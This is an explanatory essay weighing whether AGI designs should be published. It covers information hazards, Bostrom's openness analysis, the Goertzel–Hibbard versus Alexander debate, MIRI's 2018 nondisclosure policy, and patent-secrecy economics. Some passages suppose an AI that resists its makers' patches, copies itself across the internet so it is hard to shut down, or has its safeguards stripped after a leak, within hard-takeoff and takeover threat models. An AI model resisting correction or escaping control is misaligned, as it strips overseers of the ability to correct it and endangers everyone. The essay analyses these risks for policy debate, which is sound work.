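# Publishing AGI designs: does disclosure speed safe progress or dangerous capability?

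## What counts as publishing an AGI design, and what could it change?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system that would match or exceed people at nearly all intellectual tasks. An AGI design is the technical information that would let a competent group build such a system, or a large part of one: the architecture, the training method and the findings behind them. People who work on AI disagree about whether someone with such a design should publish it.

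Suppose thirty researchers find a training method that cuts the cost of building general AI to a tenth. They have tested it at small scale and expect it to work at large scale. They could post a paper with every detail, or tell nobody and build the system themselves. They could also brief a government, share the method with two rival laboratories they trust, publish only what they learned about safety, or announce that the method exists without describing it. Every option except telling nobody is a form of disclosure, which means making technical information available to people outside the group that produced it, whether to everyone or to a chosen few.

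### What there is to disclose

The smallest disclosure is the fact that something works. In *Information Hazards*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2011) notes that once somebody has shown that a nuclear bomb is possible, others are more likely to succeed in building one, even if they learn nothing else. He defines an information hazard as a risk that arises from the spread of true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it, and he distinguishes these hazards by the form the information takes. A blueprint for a thermonuclear weapon is a data hazard because its details are dangerous. The general idea of making a bomb from a fission reaction is an idea hazard because a well-prepared team may be able to work out the details from the idea alone.

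Concealment can also help an adversary. An adversary has many possible approaches to explore, and anything that draws attention to a good one shortens the search, even when the facts are already in print. Bostrom warns that clumsy attempts at suppression can do this, since an adversary who notices them may infer that the secret is valuable. If the thirty researchers stop publishing overnight, their rivals may well guess that they are hiding something important.

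A developer can publish more than the bare fact and the idea. It can disclose the architecture and the training recipe, which cover how the parts of the system fit together, what data go in, in what order and with which settings. It can also release the code and the data themselves. The AI safety researcher Viktoriya Krakovna (2016), in *Clopen AI*, considers papers and data both more essential to research than code and less dangerous to share, because a reader often cannot reconstruct the code from them. Results can depend on settings that are hard to get right and on differences between machines. She ranks all the code needed to run an AGI as the most dangerous thing to share, because anyone with enough computing power could start the system, and it would be difficult to shut down or to keep from copying itself across the internet. Her ranking presumably holds best for readers with few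 resources, since a rival laboratory with hundreds of engineers would have much less trouble turning a paper into working code.

Code is also a smaller part of an AI system than Krakovna's essay suggests. Most of a modern system's ability resides in its weights, the billions of numerical parameters that a neural network acquires in training. If a developer releases these, known as open weights, anyone with the hardware can run and alter the model without paying for the training run, but they don't learn how to train a better one. A published training method teaches them that, though they still have to pay for the run. Krakovna's warning about code that anyone could start now applies mainly to weights.

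A group's other disclosures reveal little about how to build the system. They include measurements of progress (what the system can do and how fast it is improving), safety methods (how to test, restrain or correct it), and the group's goals and governance. Krakovna classes goals, forecasts and the make-up of ethics boards as "strategic" rather than technical information. Disclosures outside the design can still reveal some technical information. If the thirty researchers report a high test score and how little computing power it took, every competitor learns that such a score is possible with much less computing power.

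### From blueprints to training recipes

In the 2000s an AGI design often meant a plan for a whole mind. One example is CogPrime, the design behind Ben Goertzel's open-source project OpenCog. *CogPrime Overview* presents it as "a conceptual and technical design for a thinking machine" and judges it plausible, though nobody could be sure, that the full system would reach human-level general intelligence once tuned and tested. The long version, which includes Goertzel, Pennachin and Geisweiller's *Engineering General Intelligence, Part 2* (2014), fills two volumes and more than 1,000 pages. Hardware was less of a concern, because Goertzel had come to expect in the 1990s that the first digital mind would run on a network of ordinary PCs, perhaps with some larger servers. If a design like that had worked, publishing it would have given nearly everyone nearly everything they needed to build an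 AGI.

Today's developers choose an architecture that takes a few pages to describe, train it on enormous amounts of text and other data, and then train it further on tasks and feedback. The system's ability to reason comes out of this process, not from rules the developers wrote down. The knowledge that separates a leading developer from its rivals is therefore mostly a recipe, along with many experimental findings about which choices still work as the system grows. Following the recipe requires a data centre full of specialised chips, so most people who read it could not use it.

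Bostrom observed in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, a 2016 report that became a journal article in 2017, that if everybody has the same algorithms, the main differences left between developers are computing power and data. A published recipe then matters mainly through the firms and governments that can afford to follow it. An algorithmic insight, meaning an idea that gives more capability from the same computing power or data, increases their number. If a new method cuts the cost of a training run from $1 billion to $100 million, many organisations that could never have paid the first sum can pay the second. The thirty researchers hold a finding of this sort, for which the old worry about blueprints again comes closest to being right.

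### Bostrom's verdict on each kind of openness

Bostrom treats openness as having many dimensions, each a matter of degree, and evaluates different kinds of openness separately. He notes that most leading developers in 2016 were highly open, but that even the most open could have gone further, for instance by installing always-on webcams and microphones so that outsiders could listen in on research conversations.

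| Kind of openness | Short term | Long term |
|---|---|---|
| Science, algorithms and source code | Good: existing techniques spread sooner | Risky close to the arrival of advanced AI, perhaps harmless well before it |
| Data | Good, with care for privacy | Much like science and code, though many data sets serve one application and help research little |
| Safety techniques and risk analysis | Good | Good, provided they do not reveal too much else |
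| Capabilities and expected progress | Good | Mixed: society can prepare, but developers may race harder |
| Goals, values and governance | Good | Good: rivals have more reason to trust and cooperate |

The short-term column is so uniform because he expects the economic gains from faster spread to outweigh the harms, with exceptions such as code for autonomous weapons. He also expects the effect to be small, because researchers at Google, Facebook, Microsoft and Baidu were already presenting their latest work at conferences when he wrote, which left less to make public.

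Whether publishing science and code is good in the long term depends mostly on competition, because a leading developer with rivals close behind cannot pause to make its system safe without losing its lead. It also depends on values, so people who agree on all the facts about publication can still disagree about whether to publish. Almost 1% of the world's people die each year, and Bostrom accepts that someone who gives strong priority to people now alive has a reason to want advanced AI sooner, and therefore to favour openness that speeds it up. Someone who gives future generations equal weight should care mainly about the total risk of catastrophe, and from that standpoint a closer race looks bad.

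Openness about capabilities and openness about code can even have opposite effects on government control. A government that knows what the leading systems can do can tell when to step in and take over a project, but there is less to take over if the code has already spread across the world. Bostrom also describes a disagreement about who should be informed. Technocrats would brief only experts because they fear a repeat of Europe's dispute over genetically modified crops, while democrats answer that the stakes are too high to leave to programmers, executives and officials.

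He argues all this from plausible mechanisms and calls the analysis tentative and preliminary. The list is also dated because it has no separate entry for weights. Its most lasting part may be the claim that a developer can often be open about one thing and closed about another, because that splits the yes-or-no question of whether to publish into several smaller ones.

### Compared with what would have happened anyway

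The effect of publishing is the difference between what happens with it and what would have happened without it. If three other laboratories would find the method within two months anyway, publication brings it to them at most two months early. If nobody else is close, it may bring it years early. The same test applies to the benefits. If outsiders would have found a safety flaw anyway, the paper that helped them find it should not be credited with the discovery. Unpublished designs can also spread, because staff and interns take what they know to new employers.

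Bostrom uses this test to qualify his conclusion about science and code. If advanced AI is still far off, whatever a laboratory publishes today will probably have spread by the final stage anyway, so openness now need not make the final race closer. A project could then start open and close later, but he sees two problems with this. A developer that can close at any time cannot credibly promise to share the benefits of advanced AI, and that promise was one of the main attractions of openness. Closing may also be harder than opening, in which case starting closed keeps more options available.

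A small model in the same paper helps show where publication makes the most difference. Suppose an AGI needs *k* separate ideas, and each researcher finds any given idea at a rate *r* per year. A group of *n* researchers working for *y* years then finds a given idea with probability *p* = 1 − e^(−*rny*), and finds all of them with probability *p*^*k*. Bostrom calls the model too simple to be realistic and uses it to compare large groups with small ones. We can also use it to compare publishing an idea with withholding it. If somebody publishes one of the ideas, the group needs only *k* − 1 more, and its chance of success is multiplied by 1/*p*.

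With invented numbers of five ideas, five years and a 2% yearly rate per researcher, a lone researcher has about a 10% chance of finding any one idea. Publishing one of the five multiplies that person's overall chance of success by ten, but only from roughly 8 in a million to 8 in 100,000. A group of fifty has a 97% chance with or without publication, while a group of ten goes from 10% to 16%. Publication therefore matters most for groups in the middle, which are good enough to use the idea but not sure to find it themselves. The model treats all ideas as equally hard and leaves out computing power, so the figures mean little. The pattern is more believable because it depends only on some groups having almost no chance even with help and others not needing it.

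### Five ways publication could matter

Compared with that baseline, publication could change the pace of research, the amount and quality of safety work, the spread of the method to other developers, the competition among them, and the money and staff the publishing group attracts.

Publishing may speed up research because other people can build on a finding instead of repeating the work. Bostrom doubts that a bit more openness would change the speed of AI development by more than a modest amount, and he gives this effect less weight than he gives competition.

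Keeping an AGI design secret prevents outsiders from examining it for safety problems or improving its capability, so the case for publishing depends on whether safety or capability would gain more from disclosure. Favoring safety on purpose is an example of differential progress, which EA Forum's *Differential progress* defines as hastening progress that reduces risk and delaying progress that increases it. Bostrom introduced the idea as an alternative to slowing technology as a whole. The standard example is climate policy. In *Risk-sensitive innovation*, Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2024) point to the deliberate advancement of low-emission technologies and propose the same attention to timing for synthetic biology and AI. Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon, quoted in LessWrong's *Differential intellectual progress*, want AI safety work to outpace capability work so that safe superhuman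 systems arrive before arbitrary ones.

Krakovna suggests that a developer could release the code for the objective function, which specifies the system's goal, and withhold the optimisation code that makes the system good at achieving that goal. The public could then check whether the objective reflects society's values without learning how to build the system. The idea is attractive but fits present systems poorly. The objective in the first stage of training a language model is roughly to predict the next word, which reveals almost nothing about how the finished model will behave. Its behaviour depends much more on the examples and feedback used later in training, which are part of the recipe that a developer would want to withhold.

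The effect of publishing the method depends on who can use it and how careful they are. One reader with a data centre and no interest in safety may matter more than a thousand readers without chips.

Publishing a design could affect competition by shortening the front developer's lead over the next, in time or in capability. A group that publishes its method may lose months it would have spent making the system safe. The effect differs if the front developer is careless, because it would not have used that time well.

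Publishing brings a group money, and it attracts staff because researchers like to build a reputation. Bostrom counts recruitment among the private gains from openness, which he sets aside because his subject is what is good for the world. In practice, private gains are hard to separate from effects on the world. If the thirty researchers publish, they may hire the people they need to stay ahead, but the same paper helps the groups behind them catch up.

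## Why have AGI researchers disagreed about publishing?

Most people in this debate agree that AGI could be disastrous, but they disagree about where the disaster would start. Ben Goertzel and Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin-Madison, worry most about a small group that builds AGI in private, makes mistakes outsiders can't catch, and perhaps uses the system for its own ends. The blogger Scott Alexander and the researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety nonprofit in Berkeley, worry more about a careless stranger who gets the design before anyone knows how to control the result.

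MIRI and Goertzel worked together before they disagreed about publishing. In 2007 MIRI, then called the Singularity Institute, made Goertzel its director of research and sponsored an open-source AGI project that he led. In 2018 MIRI stopped publishing most of its results.

### The early case for an open design

In *Open Source AI* (2008), Hibbard argues that because AGI would change everybody's life, its designers and funders are acting as humanity's agents, whether or not they want to be. Agents sometimes serve themselves at the expense of those they represent. The usual protection is to let those people see what their agents are doing, and Hibbard thinks that for AGI this requires an open design.

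Hibbard also argued that openness would catch errors. Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, hoped to prove mathematically that an AI would stay friendly as it changed. Hibbard doubted that anyone could, because an AI has to carry out its intentions in the physical world, and nobody can prove what it will achieve there. Without a proof, he argued, the next best thing is to have as many capable people as possible look for flaws. If someone did produce a proof, other mathematicians would still need to check it.

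Hibbard accepted that secrecy about nuclear weapons has arguably served humanity well. But an elite that uses nuclear weapons destroys productive capacity and loses its legitimacy, so it has reasons not to use them, whereas an elite that used AGI selfishly would gain power without losing productive capacity. He expected democratic governments to use an open design to beat malicious builders, partly because years or decades might pass between human-level AI and any explosive growth in its intelligence.

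*Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness* (Goertzel and Pitt, 2012) is more tentative and calls its preference for openness intuitive. Goertzel and Pitt distrust self-appointed elites, even virtuous ones. A closed group can lose control of its secret when outsiders seize it by force, when someone subverts its leaders, or when a member defects for money or power. They admit that terrorists could copy an open project, but point out that terrorist groups make little use of the dangerous knowledge that is already public, apparently because few of their members can turn published research into working systems. They don't estimate how far this protection extends, and it applies less well to a competent laboratory in a hurry.

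Their last recommendation is to develop advanced AGI sooner rather than later. They wanted AGI and the theory of its ethics to develop together, before there was enough computing infrastructure for people unconcerned with ethics to rush ahead by brute force. By that reasoning, publication that speeds up research also makes it safer. The argument was stronger in 2012 than it is now, because developers have since built that infrastructure.

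### Alexander's careless reader

OpenAI launched in December 2015 and promised to make everything it developed available to everyone. The journalist Steven Levy asked its founders whether this would empower a Dr. Evil, and Sam Altman answered that if many people had AIs, those AIs would probably stop the occasional bad actor. Alexander replied the same month in *Should AI Be Open?* (2015), an essay on his blog Slate Star Codex.

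He thinks Dr. Evil is the wrong villain, because anyone who could actually control a superintelligent AI would already have solved the hardest problem. His own contest is between Dr. Good, who tests his AI for as long as it takes to be sure of it, and Dr. Amoral, who just wants to finish first. The argument can be set out as five premises:

1. Building an AGI without making it safe is faster and easier than building a safe one.
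2. Someone who has the published design can get it running quickly.
3. Among all the people able to do this, at least one will not wait for the safety work.
4. The first very powerful system leaves no time for a safer one to correct it.
5. Its makers cannot reliably control or repair it if they have got it wrong.

If all five are true, publishing lets the most careless capable person set the pace for everybody. Alexander hoped the best researchers would join Dr. Good and give him enough of an advantage to win despite his slower method, but publishing shares that advantage with everyone else.

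The premise about time depends on a hard takeoff, a jump from modest to overwhelming ability within perhaps a month. Alexander finds this plausible because evolution took about twenty million years to get from cows to hominids with spears, but only tens of thousands to get from there to nuclear weapons. Most of the practical differences in intelligence may therefore lie in a narrow range, which an AI with the right basic principles might cross simply by running on more hardware. He expects control to be difficult because programs do what programmers wrote, not what they meant. When Google Maps sends a driver over a cliff, Google patches it, but an AI more powerful than its makers might resist the patch.

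Alexander grants that openness makes sense if progress is slow and control is easy, since many comparable AIs would then exist and the main question would be who owns them. But he thinks a monopoly would be less bad than extinction, and he doubts it would last. He argues that a company a quarter as powerful as the US government would provoke a response unless its AI could defeat the military before anybody noticed. An AI that advanced that fast would mean a hard takeoff, in which case nobody should release the design. This seems to me the best argument in the essay, though it assumes that governments would notice a slower accumulation of power and act on it.

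In an email that Willison (2024) quotes, OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever also accepted that if there is a hard takeoff and safe AI is harder to build than unsafe AI, publishing everything helps unscrupulous people.

The weak point in Alexander's essay is the step from having a design to being able to run it. The essay opens with a parable in which idealists, afraid of a nuclear monopoly, invent a bomb that anyone can make from Model T parts and post the instructions to every household. Any mistake in building it destroys the hemisphere. Following a present-day training recipe takes a data centre, so far fewer people could act as the essay's Dr. Amoral than there are households, though one would be enough for the argument to hold.

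### Speed, detection and Dr. Good's character

By March 2016 Goertzel and Hibbard were collecting signatures on a petition for open AI. *Humans for Transparency in Artificial Intelligence*, the article they wrote with colleagues to support it, repeats the point about finding flaws and adds that poor countries would not have to wait until a company found it profitable to serve them. Many readers objected that open AGI would arm bad or careless people, and both men replied.

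Hibbard (2016), in *A Defense of Humans for Transparency in Artificial Intelligence*, mostly disputes the hard takeoff. He argues that the first human-level AI will need computing power that only a few institutions have, and that the institution that wins the race will already be using its computers efficiently, so it will have little room to suddenly increase its computing power or efficiency. Intelligence also depends on knowledge, which an AI can only gather over time by interacting with the world. A project would therefore be hard to keep secret, and a government under public pressure could stop it. Hibbard similarly argues in *The Asilomar AI Principles Should Include Transparency About the Purpose and Means* that algorithms give bad actors little advantage, because they need data more and others can detect them collecting it.

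The part about computing power has held up, but the part about data has not. Developers train language models largely on existing text, and a group can collect a great deal of it without attracting attention. A data centre is much easier to see, although an outsider still doesn't know what its owner is training there.

Hibbard also asks in reply how anyone knows that Dr. Good is good. He feared social manipulation most, because it would follow naturally from what internet companies already did. An AI that talks as well as a person could slip persuasion into ordinary conversation on behalf of whoever paid for it. Hibbard (2019) later warned in *We Need AI Transparency* that whoever controls the most intelligent servers will have absolute power and be corrupted by it. Alexander offers little answer to this beyond saying that a corrupt ruler is better than human extinction.

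The remedy may not have to be an open design. Hibbard's example is Volkswagen, which could misrepresent what its emissions software did because the code was a trade secret. An inspector with access to the code could have exposed this without Volkswagen publishing anything. In *Getting the word out about the petition*, Hibbard (2016) asked supporters to spread the petition. Krakovna replied that it combined two demands. She supported transparency about what AI is used for and how it works, but thought it would be dangerous to open-source advanced AI, especially buggy code that laypeople might run. Hibbard's worry about corruption shows that someone outside the project must be able to inspect it, but not that the design must be public.

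### Goertzel's reply and the one-trick premise

In his response, *Transparent AGI* (2016), Goertzel concedes that it might be safer to leave any particular AGI with a chosen group than to spread it around. That depends on how good the group is, how many clever but irresponsible people there are, how much hardware the system needs, and whether the people left out would start a fight over it. But he objects that critics treat the AGI as a fixed object to be shared or kept, when a project's openness affects what it builds.

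He expects an open project to build a sturdier and more benevolent system because more kinds of people would work on it. He compares building AGI to writing the core of an operating system, which open-source programmers have done very well with Linux. He also thinks a small, altruistic elite would lose little from openness, since it could take the public code and perfect its own version. But Dr. Amoral could also take the code and remove whatever made it safe.

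He also thinks commercial aims bias design. Even a company with harmless goals will steer its researchers towards some directions and away from others, so they will miss promising ideas and certain risks. This is plausible, but it is an objection to companies rather than to secrecy. A nonprofit with no product to sell could keep its designs secret without this bias, and a company would still have a product to sell if it published its designs.

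He adds that few companies keep a secret for long, because employees come and go. If AGI takes years of gradual improvement, the half-finished system will leak anyway. Other people will also react to a project's secrecy. A closed commercial AGI would look like a tool for manipulating the public, and a closed military one could start an arms race.

Goertzel acknowledges that secrecy would be reasonable to argue for if AGI turns out to need a fairly small and simple design, so that anyone who "knows the trick" can far outperform everything before it. That argument also depends on trusting the people who hold the trick. But he expects the first powerful AGI to combine many different components. A large community could then contribute to parts that no company would bother with, and there would be less reason for secrecy.

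I think this concession covers more cases than it appears to. A system with many parts can still come down to one trick if all the other parts are public. In Bostrom's model of an AGI that needs several separate ideas, a rival who has all but one needs only the last. The thirty researchers with their cheaper training method may be in that position, because the rest of the recipe is largely known. So whether an idea counts as "the trick" depends partly on how much others have already published.

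Goertzel suggests that someone should draw a decision tree. Here is a small one with invented numbers. Suppose that under secrecy a reckless or hostile group has a 5% chance of getting the first AGI and would then cause a catastrophe 90% of the time, while anyone else who got it first would cause one 30% of the time. The total risk is 0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.3, or 33%. If publication raises the reckless group's chance to 20%, that group alone contributes 18 percentage points of risk. For openness to be safer overall, as his argument requires, it would have to cut everyone else's catastrophe rate from 30% to below about 19%.

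If Alexander is right that a reckless group nearly always starts first, say 80% of the time, that case alone contributes 72 percentage points of risk, and no improvement in anyone else's AGI can offset it. Only an open design that stays safe even in reckless hands could reduce that risk. Goertzel calls his own argument far from a knockout. It depends most on how much openness improves a design, and he has no figures for that.

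### Research closure

In November 2017 Yudkowsky listed what an AGI project would need before a researcher who cared about the common good could join it. MIRI published the list four and a half years later as *Six Dimensions of Operational Adequacy in AGI Projects* (Yudkowsky, 2022). The six requirements are research closure, trustworthy command, strong security, a commitment to the common good, a deep understanding of how to align AI (make it pursue what its makers intend), and enough resources to stay ahead.

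Research closure is the ability to keep ideas and code within a trustworthy part of the organisation, so that they do not get out by default. At the lowest level in Yudkowsky's grading, colleagues tolerate a researcher who doesn't publish, though somebody always says that another group will publish the same idea in six months. At the adequate level, everyone on the project agrees with closure, and people see only the information they need. Security against theft is a separate requirement, and he wants enough of it that a major government could not quietly steal the code without an unusual effort.

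Yudkowsky's reason is that he expects the first developers will probably spend at least a year with an AGI that they can't yet use safely for the one task that matters, which is to stop anyone else from building one that destroys the world. During that year, someone with the code could remove the safeguards, run it at full power and cause the disaster at once. He thinks leaked ideas would be nearly as bad, and guesses that a rival who had the main ideas and lessons could build an unsafe version with 10% of the labour. He doesn't derive this figure, and if the rival still needed 80% of the labour, a leak of ideas would hardly matter.

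His argument does not support secrecy at whichever company is ahead. In 2017 he thought no existing project was even close to good enough. He also wanted technical leaders to be able to erase the disks if their board suddenly decided to release the AI. Hibbard would presumably see these leaders as engineers who answer to nobody.

Secrecy has limits even when a project publishes nothing. A reader commenting on Yudkowsky's list pointed out that researchers can resign and take what they have learned to a competitor. In a later discussion, Yudkowsky himself said that a handful of cooperating projects could not prevent somebody else from building a lethal AGI "3 months or 2 years later". On this view, secrecy can only delay dangerous AGI, and its value depends on whether anyone can make use of the delay.

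### Why MIRI stopped publishing by default

Soares (2018), then MIRI's executive director, announced a policy of keeping most results inside the organisation unless somebody explicitly decided to release them, usually because of a specific benefit to safety. The policy covered safety research, not a plan for an AGI. MIRI was looking for new foundations for optimisation (the process by which a learning system gets better at a task) that people could understand more easily than today's neural networks. Soares called the aim "deconfusion", meaning getting clear enough about a subject to stop talking nonsense about it.

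MIRI could not tell in advance which insights would be dangerous. Soares writes that a successful theory of alignment might turn out to be like interval arithmetic, a way of calculating that keeps track of rounding errors. Interval arithmetic makes computers more reliable but not faster, so whoever discovers something like it should tell everyone. The theory might instead be like probability theory, which can't recognise a cat in a photograph by itself but was central to the discovery of the machine learning that can. Since nobody may know which for years, Soares concludes that MIRI should delay publishing.

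Another of Soares's reasons is that researchers who know they will publish tend to avoid ideas they haven't yet checked for danger, and checking takes so much effort that they often never do it. He says this kept them from exploring a wide range of ideas that might contain most of the insights MIRI wanted. When MIRI held retreats where everyone understood that nothing would be shared, researchers reported that they thought more freely and that their brainstorming went further. The new policy let them explore ideas before deciding whether to publish.

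This is a serious point, but the evidence for it is the researchers' own impressions, with no comparison of what they produced. The point also supports delaying publication more than permanent secrecy, because a researcher who trusts the later review can think just as freely.

The remaining reasons are about time. Soares believed that early work on a new science often comes from isolated people, who don't have to keep translating their ideas into everyone else's language, and he noted that start-up founders like working in "stealth mode" for a similar reason. MIRI felt it was in a hurry and preferred to put its effort into research rather than writing for outsiders. He also thought outsiders would get little from half-formed ideas. Physicists did not need to read Michael Faraday's notebooks on electricity once James Clerk Maxwell had reduced them to a few equations, and MIRI's work was still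 at the notebook stage. Plenty of other people were already doing outreach, and MIRI could always publish later, when it would know more about what was safe and whom to tell.

Soares also listed drawbacks. MIRI would find it harder to recruit and assess researchers, to get outside criticism, and to raise money, since donors would see less of the work they were funding. Other researchers would make slower progress without MIRI's ideas, and keeping secrets would take work and strain relationships. He expected these drawbacks to be substantial but still predicted a significant net speed-up.

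### What outsiders said, and what became of the research

The policy was unusual enough that Axios covered it in *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent*. Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, told Axios it was useful for somebody to try the policy, if only to generate data on the consequences.

Bensinger (2018) posted the announcement to LessWrong as *On MIRI's new research directions*, and several readers described the policy's drawbacks from their own perspective. Ben Pace thought the policy was very bad for building the field, though sensible for an organisation that cared only about its own research. Donald Hobson pointed out that it left out future researchers, such as a student who might join MIRI in five years and who learns the subject by reading what MIRI publishes. He suggested that even rough scraps would help once MIRI was confident they were safe.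 A doctoral student writing as TurnTrout said it would be frustrating to spend a dissertation rediscovering what MIRI already knew, but still thought the policy might be beneficial. The problem of inhibited thinking was familiar to David Manheim from biosecurity, where people avoid discussing defences in public in case they give attackers ideas.

Another reader, John Maxwell, pointed out that duplicated work can have benefits. NASA has had three teams write the same software independently because they are unlikely to make the same mistake. Separate AI safety groups could similarly catch each other's errors, but they would eventually have to compare results, which the policy made harder.

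In December 2020 Soares said that the research push had largely failed, meaning that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main work. By 2024 MIRI was putting policy and public communication ahead of research and seeking an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI. In comments under Yudkowsky's list, Bensinger, who worked at MIRI, said its leaders thought the research had achieved something but was progressing too slowly given how soon they expected AGI. MIRI had also begun to share more of its thinking, partly because it was less sure of the best path and had come to think franker discussion would help.

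The failure does not by itself show that the secrecy was a mistake, because the research was a long shot that might well have failed in public too. Yudkowsky and Soares also turned away from MIRI's older lines of work, much of it published, because progress there was slow as well. The outcome is slight evidence against the predicted speed-up, which was at best too small to matter. The episode didn't really provide Clark's data, because outsiders can't tell whether they could have rescued results they haven't seen, or whether publishing them would have helped someone build a dangerous system.

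Soares's own reasoning supports a better criticism of MIRI's secrecy. He wrote that if deep learning was already close to AGI, MIRI's ideas would have little time to influence anyone's capabilities, so publishing them would be less dangerous. But he would not adopt a policy that was safe only in that case. By 2022, MIRI's leaders thought AGI was too close for their research to finish in time. If they were right, publishing would have been less dangerous than they feared in 2018.

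### Where the two sides differ

Some of this disagreement is about values. Hibbard most fears that a few people will use AI to control others, while Alexander would accept a good deal of that to avoid extinction. No experiment will settle how much of one risk to accept to reduce the other. Whether a hard takeoff would happen is a factual question, but the most direct test would involve causing one. The premises below are also mainly factual, and researchers can test at least part of each against experience.

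| Premise | For openness | For secrecy | Possible test |
|---|---|---|---|
| One trick or many parts | Many parts, so a single secret matters little | One missing idea may be enough | Measure how much capability single ideas have added |
| Trustworthiness of the holder | Unwatched power corrupts | A careful group could exist | Compare developers' promises with their conduct; how much trust is enough remains a value judgement |
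| Leakage | Secrets get out anyway | Closure can hold long enough to matter | Measure how long rivals take to match unpublished results |
| Number of careless rivals | Few have the hardware, and governments can find them | One is enough | Count the groups with enough computing power and examine their safety practices |
| Who can do safety work | Many outsiders, if they can see the design | A small group that can think in private | Trace who found past flaws and methods, and what access they had |

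## Does open publication make research go faster?

Goertzel wanted AGI designs published partly because other people would improve them, while Alexander feared that someone careless might use them to build AGI first. Both assumed that publishing speeds up research, though Bostrom expected the effect to be modest. Researchers can't test this directly by rerunning AI research without publication. However, economists have studied other fields in which a war, a law or a contract changed who could use some results but not similar ones.

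### Results that came out late or early

In July 1940 Congress allowed the US Patent Office to forbid inventors from disclosing what was in their patent applications. The penalties soon included up to two years in prison. The office issued more than 11,000 of these secrecy orders during the war, in fields such as radar, cryptography and synthetic rubber, and lifted most of them together in November 1945. Gross (2022), in *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation*, treats that mass release as a natural experiment. Inventors who received an order typically waited about two and a half years longer for a patent than others in the same technical class if they applied in 1940 or 1941, but hardly any longer if they applied in 1945. Gross could therefore compare long secrecy with short secrecy, using ordinary patents from the same class and year as a baseline.

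Gross measured follow-on work by counting later patents that cited each invention. Among firms without government research contracts, secret patents from 1945 were nearly 15% more likely than those from 1940 to receive at least one citation, and they received about 1.65 times as many citations. The gap appears among patents filed three to four years later and then fades. He calls this a "lost generation" of follow-on invention. The work that would normally have come soon after the hidden inventions was missing, although people had not forgotten the inventions themselves.

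Firms with government research contracts show no such loss. They could ask permission to share a secret invention with trusted suppliers, so disclosure within a vetted group may have preserved much of the benefit. Having the government as a customer may also explain the result, and the data can't separate the two explanations.

Gross's results probably overstate the effect of secrecy alone, because the orders also suspended the patent and could keep the product off the market. When he searched the 1944 and 1946 catalogues of the chemical company Du Pont, he found almost none of the new chemical terms from secret patents. When a large share of a firm's applications in a field were made secret, the firm was less likely to patent there again, even in the late 1950s. A firm that can't sell its invention has a reason to leave the field whether or not anyone else can read about it. An AI developer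 that withholds its training method but sells access to the model doesn't have this reason to leave.

The American Inventors Protection Act, which took effect in November 2000, is a cleaner test because it brought publication forward without removing the patent right. It required the patent office to publish most applications eighteen months after filing. Previously, the office had kept them secret until it granted the patent, which took about three and a half years on average. Twenty-six Nobel laureates wrote to the Senate to oppose the change, arguing that it would harm inventors and stifle new inventions.

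*Patent Publication and Innovation* (Hegde, Herkenhoff and Zhu, 2022) compares 316,563 US patents with their European "twins", patents on the same inventions that the European office had always published at eighteen months. After the law changed, the US patents gained 14.7% more citations over ten years relative to their twins, and they took 25% to 29% less time to collect their first few citations. Part of that reduction in time is automatic, because the study counts from the application date and other inventors can hardly cite a patent they can't see.

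They also measured how much each patent overlapped with those that other inventors filed one and a half to three years later. Overlap rose between distantly related patents, which suggests that inventors were borrowing ideas they would otherwise have missed. Overlap between the most similar patents fell by about 2%, and applicants abandoned fewer applications, which is consistent with inventors seeing a rival's work early enough to do something else. Earlier publication also seems to have helped inventors find partners. According to *Patent Publication and the Market for Ideas*, it brought licensing deals in the biomedical industry forward by about ten months.

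There is little support here for the Nobel laureates' fear. Firms in fields where patents had been slowest to appear had to reveal their work much sooner under the law, yet they increased their research spending. Spending rose 4% for each additional standard deviation of exposure to the law (about sixteen months of earlier publication). But these firms could still sue anyone who copied the invention. A laboratory that posts a training method has much weaker protection, because it would struggle to tell whether a rival was using the method inside a private data centre.

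Anyone willing to search the European records could already read about the inventions in their twins, so the comparison tests the effect of making inventions easier to find more than the effect of ending secrecy. The effect on citations was larger when Hegde and colleagues used Japanese twins, which fewer American inventors could read. The gain from publishing something that had been secret everywhere might be larger still.

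The closest test for science, rather than patents, comes from the First World War. The war, and the boycott of German and other Central Powers scientists that followed, cut researchers off from work on the other side. *Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production* (Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger, 2018) compares scientists who had relied on leading research from abroad with those who had relied on leading research from home. After 1914 the first group published fewer papers in top journals, produced less work that earned Nobel nominations and introduced fewer new scientific terms that later appeared in patents. The war disrupted science in many other ways, but most of those disruptions should have affected both groups.

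The loss was twice as large for scientists who had relied on the top 1% of research as for those who had relied on the top 3%. If AI research is similar, counting papers is a poor way to judge how open a laboratory is. A laboratory that publishes nineteen of its twenty results but keeps back the best one may be withholding most of what others could have used.

### Results in print but out of reach

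Publishing a result doesn't help people who can't afford to use it. In 2001 the company Celera released a draft of the human genome that anyone could view and academics could use freely for non-commercial research. But anyone who wanted to develop a product from it had to negotiate a licence, and drug companies paid $5 million to $15 million a year for access to the data. Celera's terms stopped mattering for each gene once the public Human Genome Project had also sequenced it, and the project had sequenced all of them by 2003.

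Williams (2012), in *Intellectual property rights and innovation*, identifies 1,682 genes that fell under Celera's terms. By 2009 scientists had published an average of 1.2 papers on each, against 2.1 for other genes sequenced in the same year. By then, 3% of Celera's genes had led to a diagnostic test, against 5.4% of the others. This comparison is unfair to Celera, because the public project had targeted some of the most medically promising genes first. Williams therefore also followed the same genes before and after they became free, and compared genes that became free in 2002 with those that became free in 2003. Across her tests, Celera's terms reduced later research and product development by roughly 20% to 30%. Scientific knowledge of the genes freed in 2003 seems to have stayed about a year behind.

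Celera may still have done more good than harm. If its competition sped up the public project, some genes became available to everyone sooner. Williams's estimate leaves this out because it takes Celera's entry as given.

Genetically engineered mice provide a similar case. DuPont held patent rights over two methods of making them, Cre-lox and Onco, and academics who wanted the mice had to buy costly licences and report to the company every year. Agreements with the US National Institutes of Health in 1998 and 1999 replaced these terms with a one-page form and a small fee. *Of Mice and Academics*, by Aghion, Murray and colleagues, compared papers that cited these mice with papers that cited "knock-out" mice, which researchers made by a method the agreements did not cover.

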